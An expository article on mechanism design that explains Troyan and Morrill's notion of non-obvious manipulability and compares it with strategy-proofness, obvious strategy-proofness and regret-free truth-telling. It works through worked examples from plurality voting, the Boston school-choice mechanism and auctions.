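# Non-obvious manipulability: Troyan and Morrill's weakening of strategy-proofness, and the efficient non-dictatorial mechanisms it allows

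## Why is it so costly to rule out every profitable lie?

A mechanism, or rule, is a procedure that turns people's reported preferences into an outcome. Voting rules, auctions and the systems that assign pupils to schools are all mechanisms. A mechanism is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by lying about her preferences. In *Obvious manipulations*, the economists Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill (2020) proposed a weaker requirement, non-obvious manipulability, which allows some profitable lies and forbids only those that improve a person's best possible or worst possible outcome. The case for weakening strategy-proofness starts from a theorem of the 1970s, which showed that in voting among three or more alternatives, almost the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships.

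The subject belongs to mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how to write such rules. Much of it is practical. Li's *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) mentions auctions for radio spectrum, the clearing house that matches American medical graduates to their first jobs, and a system through which food banks swap donated goods. In each, the designer needs information that only the participants have, and the participants will wonder whether honesty is in their interest.

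### One election and one profitable lie

Conitzer and Walsh give a small example of a profitable lie in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. Three voters choose among alternatives a, b and c by plurality, where each ballot gives one point to the alternative it ranks first and the most points win. Ties go to the tied alternative that comes earliest in the alphabet. Voter 1 will put a first and voter 2 will put b first. Voter 3 likes c best, then b, then a. If she votes honestly, each alternative gets one point and a, her least favorite, wins the tie-break. If she puts b first instead, b wins with two points, which she prefers to a winning.

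The participants in a mechanism, here the voters, are called agents. Each agent has preferences, here a strict ranking (one without ties), and a profile lists every agent's preferences. A manipulation is a false report that gives the agent who makes it a better outcome than the truth would, for at least one set of reports by the others. Voter 3's vote for b is an example. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no agent has a manipulation at any profile.

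The words "at least one" make this a severe standard. *Misrepresentation of Preferences*, a teaching chapter by Bonanno, describes a version of plurality in which voter 1's favourite gets 1.5 points and the other two voters' favourites get one point each. Voter 1 can never gain by lying under this rule, but the other two sometimes can, and a single such case for either of them makes the whole rule manipulable.

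Conitzer and Walsh list several ways strategic voting can do harm, though they take seriously the doubt that it does much. An alternative that most people like may lose because everyone expects it to lose, and then nobody can tell from the ballots how popular it was. Well-informed voters get more out of their votes than badly informed ones. People also put effort into outguessing each other that they could have put into something useful. Li adds a loss of trust to these harms. The medical clearing house once wrongly told applicants that they could safely report their true preferences.

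### What else a rule should do

Strategy-proofness alone is easy to get. A rule that always elects the same candidate, whatever people report, is strategy-proof because no lie can change the outcome. But that rule is useless, so the question is which other desirable properties a strategy-proof rule can have.

The first requirement is usually efficiency. An outcome is efficient (or Pareto efficient) if no other feasible outcome is better for someone and worse for no one, and a mechanism is efficient if it always picks such an outcome. The rule that always elects candidate a is inefficient, because it elects a even when all three voters prefer b. Plurality is efficient, because the winner is always some voter's favourite and any switch would hurt that voter.

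Another desirable property is anonymity, which means that who submitted which report doesn't affect the outcome. If voters 1 and 2 swap ballots in the plurality election, the winner stays the same. A dictatorial rule, such as "elect whatever voter 1 ranks first", always chooses one fixed agent's favourite outcome, so it violates anonymity about as badly as a rule can. It is still efficient, because any other outcome would be worse for voter 1. It is also strategy-proof, because voter 1 gets their favourite by telling the truth and the other voters' reports have no effect.

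So plurality and dictatorship are both efficient. Plurality is also anonymous, but voters can sometimes gain by lying. Under dictatorship no one can gain by lying, but only one person has any say. A rule somewhere between the two would be desirable.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

There is nothing in between, at least for voting in general. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently, in papers of 1973 and 1975. Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2022), in *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules*, state the theorem in the following form. Suppose that

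- there are at least three alternatives,
- voters may hold any strict ranking of them, and
- every alternative wins under some profile.

Then a voting rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is dictatorial.

An efficient rule meets the third condition automatically, because an alternative that all voters rank first has to win. So either an efficient rule has a dictator or somebody can sometimes manipulate it.

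A counting exercise in Bonanno shows how much the theorem excludes. With two voters and three alternatives x, y and z, each voter has six possible rankings, so a voting rule is a table with 36 cells and a winner in each. There are more than 150,000 trillion such tables. If the rule must respect unanimity, meaning that an alternative wins whenever both voters rank it first, 12 cells are settled and about 282 billion tables remain. Exactly two of these are strategy-proof, and each makes a different voter the dictator.

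Bonanno's argument for this small case shows where the other tables fail. Suppose voter 1 reports the ranking x, y, z, from best to worst, and voter 2 reports y, z, x. The winner can't be z. If it were, voter 1 could put y first instead. Both voters would then have y on top, so y would win, and voter 1 prefers y to z. The winner must therefore be x or y.

Suppose x wins. Voter 2 ranks x last, so he would switch to any other ballot that made y or z win. Strategy-proofness means that no such ballot exists, so x must win whatever voter 2 reports, as long as voter 1 keeps her ranking. Similar steps extend voter 1's power to her other rankings, until all 36 cells contain her favourite. Had y won instead, voter 2 would have ended up as the dictator. A rule that lets voter 1 prevail in some conflicts and voter 2 in others always leaves a cell where one of them can get a better result by lying.

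Each condition in the theorem matters. With only two alternatives, majority voting is strategy-proof (given a fixed way to break ties), because a voter can lie only by voting for the alternative they like less, which can't help them. Dropping the third condition gains little. A rule could hold a majority vote between a and b and ignore every other alternative. Nobody could manipulate it, but c would lose even if every voter ranked it first.

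Changing the format of the ballot doesn't help either. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) derives the voting result from a broader one about game forms, which are games without the players' utilities. Only a trivial game form can guarantee every player a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the others do) for all the utilities the players might have. The broader result covers points, repeated rounds and more elaborate ballots.

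Both results concern rules without randomness. Allowing lotteries softens the conclusion only slightly. Conitzer and Walsh report a later theorem of Gibbard's, from 1977, that every strategy-proof lottery rule amounts to a random draw among rules of two kinds: those where at most one voter's ballot counts, and those where at most two alternatives can win. With three or more alternatives, the only such lottery rule that guarantees an efficient outcome is to draw a dictator at random. This treats people evenly before the draw, but it still ignores every ballot except one.

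### Restricting what people may want

Arribillaga and Bonifacio name two main ways around the theorem: restricting the preferences that agents may have, and weakening strategy-proofness.

The restriction economists know best is single-peakedness, which applies when the alternatives have a natural order, such as tax rates or places along a road. Preferences are single-peaked if there is one best point, the peak, and the alternatives get worse as one moves away from it in either direction. Someone whose ideal tax rate is 20 per cent prefers 25 to 30 and 15 to 10. The definition, stated formally in Weymark's *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (2011), doesn't determine how she compares 15 with 25.

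Suppose three neighbours must agree where to put a bus stop on a road ten kilometres long, and their peaks, or favourite spots, are at kilometres 2, 5 and 9. Under the median rule, each neighbour reports a peak and the stop goes to the middle one, which is kilometre 5 if they all tell the truth. The neighbour at 9 would like it further along, but if she reports anything else above 5, the middle report is still 5. If she reports something below 5, the stop moves towards 2, away from her. The neighbour at 2 can't gain by lying either, for the same reason, and the one at 5 already has his favourite spot.

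If the rule took the average of the three reports instead, honest reports would put the stop at about 5.33, and the neighbour at 9 could move it to 5.67 by claiming that her peak is 10. The same exaggeration wouldn't change the median.

The median rule is also anonymous, and it is efficient because moving the stop in either direction from 5 makes at least two of the three neighbours worse off. Weymark credits the economist Duncan Black with finding in 1948 that, for an odd number of voters, pairwise majority voting also selects the median peak. Here, kilometre 5 beats kilometre 7 by two votes to one. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed that when agents report only their peaks, every strategy-proof, anonymous and efficient rule is a variant of the median.

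This does escape dictatorship, but it depends on people's preferences, which the designer doesn't control. If the neighbour at 9 wants the stop outside her door or, failing that, as far away as possible, she ranks kilometre 9 first, 2 second and 5 third. She can then gain by reporting 2 instead of 9, because the reports become 2, 5 and 2 and the median moves from 5 to 2, which she prefers. Conitzer and Walsh point out that declaring rankings like hers invalid wouldn't help, because it would just force people like her to misreport.

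Impossibility results sometimes persist even when the domain is restricted, as Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2019) note in *Arrow on domain conditions*, a survey of such restrictions in the theory of collective choice. Moulin already thought that extending the one-dimensional results to two dimensions would be difficult.

### Tolerating some lies

The other approach weakens the requirement on the mechanism instead of restricting preferences. It starts from the idea that agents may not manipulate a mechanism even when they can, as *(Non-)Obvious Manipulability of Rank-Minimizing Mechanisms* (2022) points out.

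One reason voters might not tell a profitable lie is that it can be hard to compute. Conitzer and Walsh trace this idea to Bartholdi and colleagues in 1989, and a sizeable literature has followed. For some voting rules, finding a ballot that makes a given alternative win is NP-hard, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that stays fast in every case as elections grow. In its basic form, though, this work assumes that the manipulator has already seen all the other ballots. It also gives no protection to plurality, where a manipulator can check whether she can make b win by testing a single ballot, a vote for b.

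Another obstacle is that the manipulator usually hasn't seen the other ballots. Voter 3's lie in the plurality election worked because she knew, or strongly suspected, that the other two would split between a and b. Without that knowledge, she would have to consider everything they might do. Only first choices count under plurality, and it doesn't matter which voter makes which choice, so there are six cases.

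| First choices of the other two voters | Winner if voter 3 honestly votes for c | Winner if she votes for b | Effect of the lie on her |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and a | a | a | none |
| a and b | a | b | better |
| a and c | c | a | worse |
| b and b | b | b | none |
| b and c | c | b | worse |
| c and c | c | c | none |

The lie helps her in one case and hurts her in two, and in one of those two it changes the outcome from her favourite to her least favourite. The rule fails strategy-proofness solely because of the case in the second row, where the lie helps. But a voter with no idea how the others will vote has little reason to try it.

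Whether people can find a profitable lie depends on what they know. In a national election with regular polls, voters have a fair idea of which candidates can't win, and they are known to desert a favourite who has no chance. Parents who rank schools once, without seeing other families' lists, are much more like voter 3 without her inside knowledge. Troyan and Morrill's test takes that situation to the extreme by assuming that an agent knows which outcomes each of her possible reports could lead to, but nothing about what the others will report.

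## What makes a manipulation obvious?

The option set of an agent's report contains every outcome that remains possible once she submits it, as the others' reports vary. Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2023), in *Not obviously manipulable allotment rules*, credit Barberà and Peleg with first using option sets to study preference aggregation, in 1990. In the plurality election, voter 3 likes c best, then b, then a. Whether she votes for c or for b, any of the three alternatives may win, so both reports have the option set {a, b, c}.

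### Worst with worst, best with best

Suppose that an agent's true preferences are P and that she considers reporting P′ instead. Write O(P) and O(P′) for the option sets of the two reports. Troyan and Morrill call P′ an obvious manipulation if it is a manipulation and at least one of these conditions holds:

- the worst outcome in O(P′) is better than the worst outcome in O(P);
- the best outcome in O(P′) is better than the best outcome in O(P).

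"Better" and "worse" always refer to the agent's true preferences P. A mechanism is not obviously manipulable if no agent has an obvious manipulation, whatever her true preferences. This property is called non-obvious manipulability, or NOM.

Voter 3's vote for b meets neither condition, because her worst possible outcome is a and her best is c whether she lies or not. No other lie meets either condition. If the other two voters agree on an alternative, it wins however the third votes, so every ballot leaves all three alternatives possible. Plurality with three voters and three alternatives is therefore not obviously manipulable, even though voter 3 can sometimes gain by lying.

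Ikeda (2026), in *Worst-case Strategy-proofness*, treats the two conditions as separate properties, NOM-worst and NOM-best. Under NOM-worst, truth is a maximin strategy, so no other report has a better worst case. Under NOM-best, truth is a maximax strategy, so no other report has a better best case. A mechanism must have both properties to be non-obviously manipulable.

### An obvious manipulation must pay somewhere

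The definition compares the worst outcome of the lie with the worst outcome of the truth, and the best with the best, even though the two outcomes compared may require different reports from the other agents. Still, a lie that improves the worst or the best outcome must beat the truth for at least one set of the others' reports. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026) prove this in a few lines in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*.

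Suppose the lie has a better worst case than the truth. Let x be the worst outcome the agent can get by telling the truth, and take reports by the others that lead to x when the agent is truthful. Against those same reports, the lie yields something at least as good as its own worst outcome, which is better than x, so the agent does better by lying.

Now suppose the best outcome she can get by lying, y, is better than the best she can get by telling the truth. Some reports by the others lead to y when she lies. Against those same reports, telling the truth gets her at most its best outcome, which is worse than y, so she gains by lying here too.

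In a strategy-proof mechanism, no lie is ever profitable, so no lie is an obvious manipulation. Strategy-proofness therefore implies NOM. Troyan and Morrill apply the two comparisons only to profitable lies, but Ikeda points out that applying them to every lie would give the same property, since an unprofitable lie can't improve the best or worst case.

The converse fails, as plurality already shows. Arribillaga and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which three voters choose between x and y. The rule elects y if an odd number of them vote for it, and x otherwise. Take a voter who prefers y. If exactly one of the other two votes for y, her honest vote brings the total to two and x wins, whereas a vote for x would have made y win. Lying helps her in two of the four possible combinations of the others' ballots and hurts her in the other two. Yet the rule is not obviously manipulable,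 because whichever way she votes, either alternative can still win. The rule is also efficient, since a unanimous vote always elects the alternative that everybody prefers.

### The Boston mechanism

The Boston mechanism, a well-known method of school choice, fails the test. Boston's public schools used it until 2005. Each family ranks the schools, and each school has a priority order over the pupils. In the first round, each school considers only the pupils who ranked it first and admits them in order of priority until its seats run out. These admissions are final. In the second round, the remaining pupils apply to their second choices, which can admit them only if seats remain. The rounds continue down the lists in the same way.

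Suppose schools A, B and C have one seat each, and three pupils, Dana, Eli and Fay, need places. Dana prefers A to B and B to C. She has the highest priority at B and the lowest at A.

If Dana reports this ranking honestly, she may end up at C. For example, if Eli ranks A first and Fay ranks B first, they take those seats in the first round. Dana has priority over Fay at B, but the seat is gone by the time she applies. If she ranks B first instead, she is certain to get it. Her option set is {A, B, C} if she tells the truth and {B} if she lies. Lying improves her worst case from C to B, so it is an obvious manipulation.

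Eli and Fay can each rank any of three schools first, which makes nine combinations.

| First choices of Eli and Fay | Combinations | Dana's school if she ranks A first | Her school if she ranks B first | Effect of the lie on her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both A | 1 | B | B | none |
| one A, the other C | 2 | B | B | none |
| one A, the other B | 2 | C | B | better |
| neither A | 4 | A | B | worse |

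Dana's lie helps her in two of the nine combinations and hurts her in four, by losing her a place at her favourite school. Voter 3's lie in the plurality election, voting for b, also helps in two of nine combinations and hurts in four, if we keep track of which of the other two voters cast which ballot. A test that counted how often a lie helps would have to treat the two lies alike. But Dana's lie rules out her worst outcome, whereas candidate a may still win however voter 3 votes.

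The example also works with more than three seats. In a large district, a pupil who ranks a school first is guaranteed a seat if her priority there places her within the number of seats. If she truthfully ranks it second, other pupils may fill it in the first round. Both Ikeda and Troyan (2022), in *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism*, list the Boston mechanism as obviously manipulable, while some other school-choice mechanisms can be manipulated, but not obviously.

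### Recognising a lie from option sets alone

Troyan and Morrill connect best and worst cases with the everyday meaning of "obvious" through a theorem about an agent who can't reason contingently, that is, who can't work through the others' possible reports case by case. They borrow this agent from Li, who used her in 2017 to motivate obvious strategy-proofness, a stronger property. The agent knows which outcomes each of her reports can lead to, but not which reports by the others lead to which outcome. In the table, she would know the entries in each of Dana's two columns but not which entries share a row.

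Troyan recalls an example from the original article, in which a neighbourhood parent group doesn't understand the assignment algorithm, or hasn't been told about it, but has kept a record of the lists families submitted and the schools they got. He adds that such groups are quite common.

Two mechanisms are indistinguishable for an agent if each of her possible reports has the same option set under both. The theorem states that a false report is an obvious manipulation under a mechanism if and only if it is a manipulation under every mechanism indistinguishable from it.

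One direction follows from the proof above, which used only the two option sets. If a lie improves the worst or the best case under one mechanism, it does so under every mechanism with the same option sets. Under each of them, the lie therefore gives the agent a better outcome than the truth for some reports by the other agents.

For the other direction, take a lie that improves neither extreme. One can then build a mechanism with the same option sets under which the lie never pays:

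1. Pair each outcome that truth can bring with the worst outcome of the lie. The lie's worst outcome is no better than the truth's worst, so lying doesn't pay in any of these pairs.
2. Pair each outcome that the lie can bring with the best outcome of the truth. The lie's best outcome is no better than the truth's best, so lying doesn't pay in these pairs either.
3. Give each pair its own combination of reports by the others. When that combination occurs, the new mechanism produces the first outcome if the agent tells the truth and the second if she lies. Any combinations left over can repeat one of the pairs.

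The new mechanism produces every outcome in the two original option sets and no others. An agent who knows only her option sets can't tell the new mechanism from the old one, and her lie doesn't help her under the new one.

For the plurality election, one such mechanism is a dictatorship by voter 1. Under both plurality and this dictatorship, any of the three alternatives may win whatever voter 3 reports. If that is all voter 3 knows, she can't rule out the dictatorship, in which a vote for b would achieve nothing. Dana, however, knows that her lie could help, because under any mechanism where honesty may lead to C and ranking B first always leads to B, there is some situation in which the lie gets her into B and the truth doesn't.

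The construction requires the other agents to have enough possible reports, which Arribillaga and colleagues show is always true in voting with three or more alternatives. Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura (2026), in *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles*, use a construction that needs fewer reports from the others. If an outcome is possible under both of the agent's reports, they pair it with itself. The others then need only have at least as many combinations of reports as there are outcomes the agent distinguishes. This version covers voting with two alternatives and removes the original theorem's assumption of at least three agents.

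Doi and his co-authors describe NOM as strategy-proofness under mechanism uncertainty. On this reading, the agent may reason well but not know how the mechanism works. A very capable parent who has never seen the algorithm is in the same position as one who has seen it but can't follow it.

Neither parent can recognise very much, though. Dana can work out that ranking B first would sometimes beat the truth, but not when or how often. The table shows that under the actual mechanism the lie hurts in more combinations than it helps. The theorem shows that obvious manipulations are easy to identify as possible gains, not that they are worth attempting.

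### When there is no worst outcome

With finitely many outcomes, every option set has a best and a worst member, but either may be missing when the outcomes are amounts of something divisible. Suppose two people divide a litre of juice in proportion to what they ask for, and each may ask for any positive amount. Someone who asks for half a litre always gets some juice, but her share shrinks towards zero as the other person asks for more, so there is no worst outcome to compare.

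Arribillaga and Bonifacio therefore restate the worst-case condition so that a manipulation is obvious if every outcome it can produce is better than some outcome that truth-telling can produce. They prove that this is equivalent to the original condition whenever both option sets have a worst member. If the manipulation's worst outcome is better than some outcome of truth-telling, it is also better than the worst outcome of truth-telling. Conversely, if the manipulation's worst outcome is better than the worst outcome of truth-telling, so are all its other outcomes.

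When worst outcomes are missing, the restated condition can make a lie obvious even though someone who knew only the option sets would see no difference between lying and telling the truth. Suppose that the first person wants exactly half a litre and would rather have a whole litre than none. If she asks for a litre instead of a half, she may still get any amount strictly between nothing and a litre, so her option set is the same as before. The lie helps her if the other person asks for a litre, because she then gets half a litre instead of a third. Each amount she could get by lying is also better for her than some tiny amount she could get by telling the truth, so the restated condition makes the lie obvious. This can't happen in the finite case, because identical option sets have the same best and worst members.

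### When only the worst case matters

Arribillaga and Bonifacio leave out the best-case condition because it has no effect in the problem they study, which is dividing a fixed amount of a good among people with single-peaked preferences. If one person reports her peak honestly and the others' peaks add up to exactly what remains, an efficient rule must give everybody their peak. If her peak is more than the total, her best case is that the others all want nothing and she gets everything. Her best outcome from telling the truth is therefore the best she could have, so no lie can improve on it.

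With only the worst-case condition left, the test reduces to maximin strategy-proofness, which requires that no lie improve the worst outcome an agent might face. Brams, Jones and Klamler proposed this requirement in 2006 for cake-cutting, the division of a good whose parts different people value differently.

Efficient voting rules always satisfy the best-case condition too, since an agent's favourite wins if everybody else also ranks it first. *Contractual Structure and Obvious Manipulation in Many-to-Many Matching* (2026) contains a similar result for matching where agents may have several partners. In that setting, a mechanism has no best-case obvious manipulation if it is efficient and individually rational, meaning that it leaves nobody worse off than if they had not taken part.

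A stable matching mechanism can still have obvious manipulations. A matching is stable if no agents would leave their partners for one another. In one of the paper's examples, under any stable mechanism, a false report raises an agent's best possible outcome from partner v to partner w, whom the agent prefers. The worst possible outcome is having no partner, whether the report is true or false. A more familiar example is an auction in which the winner pays her own bid. A bidder can never profit by bidding exactly what the object is worth to her, but she might by bidding less.

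Cake-cutting procedures often ask people questions instead of collecting a single report. *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* (Ortega and Segal-Halevi, 2019) extends the definition to these procedures by treating a lie as answering every question as someone with different tastes would. It then compares the best and worst results of lying this way with those of answering honestly.

### Why compare extremes?

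The definition assumes that a person knows nothing about the others' reports, so the worst case covers every combination of them, however unlikely. Suppose everyone in Dana's town knew that no other family would ever rank B first. Honesty would then get her A or B, and ranking B first could only lose her the chance of getting A. The lie would still be an obvious manipulation, because the worst case includes reports that everyone knows won't occur. Ikeda objects to the assumption for elections, where people can consult polls and prediction markets, but not for matching and auctions.

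An alternative would be to ask whether a lie is better on average, but this requires much more information. Suppose Dana considers all nine combinations equally likely. Honesty then gives her A with probability 4/9, B with probability 3/9 and C with probability 2/9, while the lie gives her B for certain. If she values A at 1, C at 0 and B at u, somewhere in between, the expected value of honesty is 4/9 + u/3 and that of the lie is u. The lie is therefore better on average if u is above 2/3, and her ranking of the schools isn't enough to tell whether u is that high. The threshold would also change if she thought Eli and Fay were more likely to compete for A and B.

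A designer who relied on averages would have to make assumptions about what people believe. Bayesian incentive compatibility, a standard alternative to strategy-proofness, requires only that telling the truth be best on average, given the agents' beliefs about one another. NOM needs no such assumptions, which Troyan sees as a main advantage. He also suggests that best and worst cases are likely to be particularly salient to people, but this is a conjecture about psychology that the theorem doesn't establish. The theorem does show that the best and worst cases contain everything an agent can learn from option sets about whether a lie must sometimes help. Option sets don't include how often each outcome occurs, so an agent who knows only those sets can't compute an average.

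The test's drawback is that it compares only the best and worst outcomes of each report. For example, honesty might get voter 3 the outcomes a, b and c in three situations where a certain lie would get her a, c and c. The lie never hurts her, and in the second situation it gets her her favourite outcome instead of her second choice. Anyone who could see all three situations would tell it. But the worst outcome is a and the best is c for both reports, so the lie isn't an obvious manipulation.

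Other researchers have modelled ignorance in ways that would count this lie as a manipulation. Arribillaga and colleagues mention a 2011 approach by Conitzer and co-authors, in which a false vote is a manipulation if it does at least as well as the honest one in every situation the voter considers possible, and better in at least one. A voter who knows nothing considers every situation possible. By this standard the lie in the three situations is clearly a manipulation, while Dana's isn't, because it sometimes loses her a place at A. *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (2021) proposes a notion of truthfulness for risk-averse agents who don't know one another's preferences, and describes a mechanism that satisfies one form of it but is obviously manipulable.

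## How does it differ from obvious strategy-proofness?

Obvious strategy-proofness (OSP) is harder to satisfy than strategy-proofness because it requires that an agent can easily see that honesty is always best. Non-obvious manipulability (NOM) is easier to satisfy, since it allows lies that would benefit the agent as long as she can't easily see that they would. Li (2017) introduced OSP in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* because people understand some strategy-proof mechanisms much better than others.

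### Two auctions with the same best strategy

OSP applies to games played in steps, where an agent may have to act several times. A strategy is a plan that covers every decision she might face. OSP compares the truthful strategy with a deviation at the first points where the two call for different actions. At each of these points, the worst outcome still possible under the truthful strategy must be at least as good for her as the best outcome still possible under the deviation. An outcome is still possible if the others could act in a way that leads to it, given what the agent has seen so far. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if this condition holds against every deviation, for every agent and whatever her preferences.

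Li's main example compares two ways of auctioning a single object. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the object is worth $10 to a bidder who considers bidding $11.

| Highest bid by anyone else | If she bids $10 | If she bids $11 |
|---|---|---|
| below $10 | she wins and pays that bid | she wins and pays that bid |
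| between $10 and $11 | she loses | she wins and pays more than $10 |
| above $11 | she loses | she loses |

The higher bid matters only in the middle row, where it makes her pay more than the object is worth to her. A bid of $9 would matter only if the highest other bid were between $9 and $10, and she would then miss the chance to buy the object at a profit. The same reasoning applies to every other false bid, so the auction is strategy-proof.

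The auction still fails Li's test. Bidding truthfully and deviating first differ when she submits her bid. If she bids $10, at worst she loses and makes nothing. If she bids $11, at best nobody else bids more than zero and she makes a profit of $10. To see that truthful bidding is best, she has to compare the two bids for each possible set of rival bids.

In an ascending auction, the price starts low and rises, and bidders can quit for good at any time. The last one left wins at the current price. For a bidder who values the object at $10, the truthful strategy is to stay until the price reaches $10 and then quit. If the price is now $6 and she quits, she makes nothing. If she keeps to her plan, she either wins at a price between $6 and $10 or leaves with nothing, so the worst outcome of being truthful is as good as the best outcome of quitting early. Once the price is above $10, quitting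 gives her zero and staying can only win her the object at a loss, so the ascending auction passes the test at every price.

In theory the two auctions are equivalent, because deciding when to quit amounts to choosing a bid, but people play them differently. Li describes a 1987 experiment in which Kagel and co-authors told each subject what a virtual prize was worth to them and had them bid in one of the two formats 30 times. Truthful bidding makes the price equal the second-highest value, which happened in 76 per cent of the ascending auctions but in no more than 20 per cent of the sealed-bid ones. Li's own experiment compared three obviously strategy-proof mechanisms, each with a merely strategy-proof one that has the same outcomes. In all three pairs, subjects played the best strategy more often in the obviously strategy-proof version, even after five rounds with feedback.

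OSP assumes that an agent can plan ahead. At a price of $6, staying is safe only because the bidder can rely on herself to quit at $10. *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design* (Pycia and Troyan, 2023) develops a family of standards for agents who plan only some of their future decisions.

### From the strongest property to the weakest

Every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is strategy-proof. To see why, suppose an agent does better by deviating than by telling the truth, given some behaviour by the others. The game goes the same way under both strategies until they first call for different actions. Both outcomes are still possible at that point, so the best outcome of deviating is better than the worst outcome of telling the truth, and the mechanism fails Li's test for obvious strategy-proofness.

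Strategy-proofness in turn implies NOM, since an obvious manipulation has to pay somewhere. Neither implication holds in reverse.

| Mechanism | Obviously strategy-proof | Strategy-proof | Not obviously manipulable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending auction | yes | yes | yes |
| Second-price sealed-bid auction | no | yes | yes |
| Plurality | no | no | yes |
| Boston mechanism | no | no | no |

The entry for plurality also holds beyond the small example given earlier. Aziz and Lam (2021) prove in *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* that plurality is not obviously manipulable for any number of voters and alternatives from three upwards.

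OSP is stronger than strategy-proofness, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies to it. OSP also excludes some mechanisms that strategy-proofness allows. For example, Li shows that with three or more agents, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can reproduce the outcomes of top trading cycles, a procedure for exchanging objects. Of the two concepts, only NOM widens a designer's choice of efficient, non-dictatorial mechanisms.

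### Safe honesty and profitable lies

The second-price auction shows how the two tests differ. If a bidder bids her true value of $10, her worst result is zero and her best is a profit of $10. If she bids $11, her worst result is a loss of about $1 and her best is again a profit of $10. The false bid improves neither her worst result nor her best, so it isn't an obvious manipulation. OSP instead compares the worst result of the honest bid, zero, with the best result of the false one, $10, so the auction fails OSP.

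Both tests are motivated by an agent who can't reason contingently. A strategy is obviously dominant if it passes the OSP test against every deviation. Li proves that this holds if and only if the strategy is dominant in every mechanism that the agent can't tell apart from the actual one. Troyan and Morrill's theorem has the same form, but its condition is that a lie is a manipulation in all those mechanisms.

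For example, this bidder can't distinguish the second-price auction from a third-price auction, in which the winner pays the third-highest bid. In both, any bid may lose, or may win at a price no higher than the bid. Suppose the other bids are $10.50 and $4. In the third-price auction, a bid of $11 wins the object for $4, while an honest bid of $10 loses. In the second-price auction, bidding $11 never helps her. Since she can't tell which auction she is in, she can't be sure that honesty is best or that bidding $11 would ever help.

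OSP and NOM differ in how they assume agents behave when unsure whether to tell the truth. According to *Willy Wonka Mechanisms* (Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre, 2024), agents under OSP tell the truth only if it is obvious that they should, whereas agents under NOM lie only if lying is obviously worthwhile. NOM therefore relies on people being honest when in doubt, which they may not be. In Kagel's sealed-bid auctions, the subjects often bid untruthfully even though no false bid could have helped them.

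### What changes when a game is played in steps

For strategy-proofness, it is enough to study mechanisms in which everybody reports their preferences once. A designer can replace any mechanism played in steps with one that collects the reports at the start and carries out each agent's best strategy for her. If truth-telling was a dominant strategy in the original mechanism, it still is in the new one. This is a version of the revelation principle.

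The revelation principle fails for OSP. The ascending auction is OSP, but turning it into a one-shot mechanism produces the second-price auction, which is not. Once the price in the ascending auction reaches $6, nobody can win at $1, so that possibility drops out of the comparison. In the sealed-bid auction, winning at $1 is still possible when the bidder chooses her bid, so the comparison includes it.

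Even a dictatorship can fail to be obviously strategy-proof if the designer collects ballots that don't count. Suppose three voters submit ballots but only voter 1's counts. Any alternative may win whatever voter 2 reports, so the worst outcome of his honest ballot is worse than the best outcome of a false one. The dictatorship becomes obviously strategy-proof if the designer asks only voter 1 for a ballot.

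Troyan and Morrill defined NOM for one-shot reports and left open whether mechanisms with several steps could achieve more. In *Non-Obvious Manipulability in Extensive-Form Mechanisms*, Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre extend the definition by applying the test each time an agent answers a question. The best outcome still possible after a truthful answer must be at least as good as the best possible after a false one, and the same must hold for the worst outcomes.

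Under this definition, having players move in turn can introduce obvious manipulations. Suppose the three voters in the plurality election announce their votes one at a time. Voter 3, who likes c best, then b, then a, speaks last, after hearing one vote for a and one for b. If she votes for c, a is certain to win on the tie-break, but if she votes for b, b wins. Lying now improves both her best and her worst case, though it improved neither under a secret ballot.

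Archbold and his co-authors ask whether using several steps can ever help in mechanisms with payments. They prove that the revelation principle holds in two settings, meaning that if a mechanism with several steps can allocate goods in a certain way without obvious manipulations, so can a one-shot mechanism. In the first setting, each agent's private information is a single number, such as the value of a unit of the good to her. The second has only two agents, one of whom has just two possible sets of preferences.

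They leave other settings open, but a short argument from their definition seems to cover those too. A mechanism that passes the test at every step can be changed so that everyone reports at the start, with the same outcomes and payments. In the original game, the point where the truth and a given lie first lead to different actions may depend on what the others report.

- The lie's best outcome arises at one of these points, where truth could have led to something at least as good.
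- The truth's worst outcome also arises at one of these points, where the lie could have led to something at least as bad.

If truth and the lie never diverge under the others' reports, they lead to the same outcome. The lie therefore improves neither the best nor the worst outcome in the one-shot version. This argument doesn't work for OSP, because combining the points where truth and the lie diverge may mean comparing the worst outcome of truth at one point with the best outcome of the lie at another.

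### Regret-free truth-telling

Regret-free truth-telling, introduced by Marcelo Fernandez, is another weakening of strategy-proofness. It requires that an agent never regret reporting honestly after she sees the outcome. She knows the rule, so she can infer which reports by the others fit what she sees. She regrets her honesty if some lie would have done at least as well against all of those reports and better against at least one.

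Every strategy-proof mechanism is regret-free in this sense, but plurality isn't. If voter 3 votes honestly for c and a wins, the others must have cast either two votes for a or one each for a and b. A vote for b would have made no difference in the first case and would have elected b in the second, so she regrets voting for c. NOM therefore doesn't imply regret-free truth-telling. In *Regret-free truth-telling voting rules*, Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fernandez (2022) prove that regret-free truth-telling is equivalent to strategy-proofness for rules that consider only first choices, such as plurality.

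Rules that use more information can do better. A maxmin rule elects the alternative whose lowest position on any ballot is highest. The three economists show that such a rule is regret-free if one fixed voter's ranking breaks the ties. Chen and Möller (2024) prove in *Regret-free truth-telling in school choice with consent* that a mechanism called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance is regret-free although it isn't strategy-proof.

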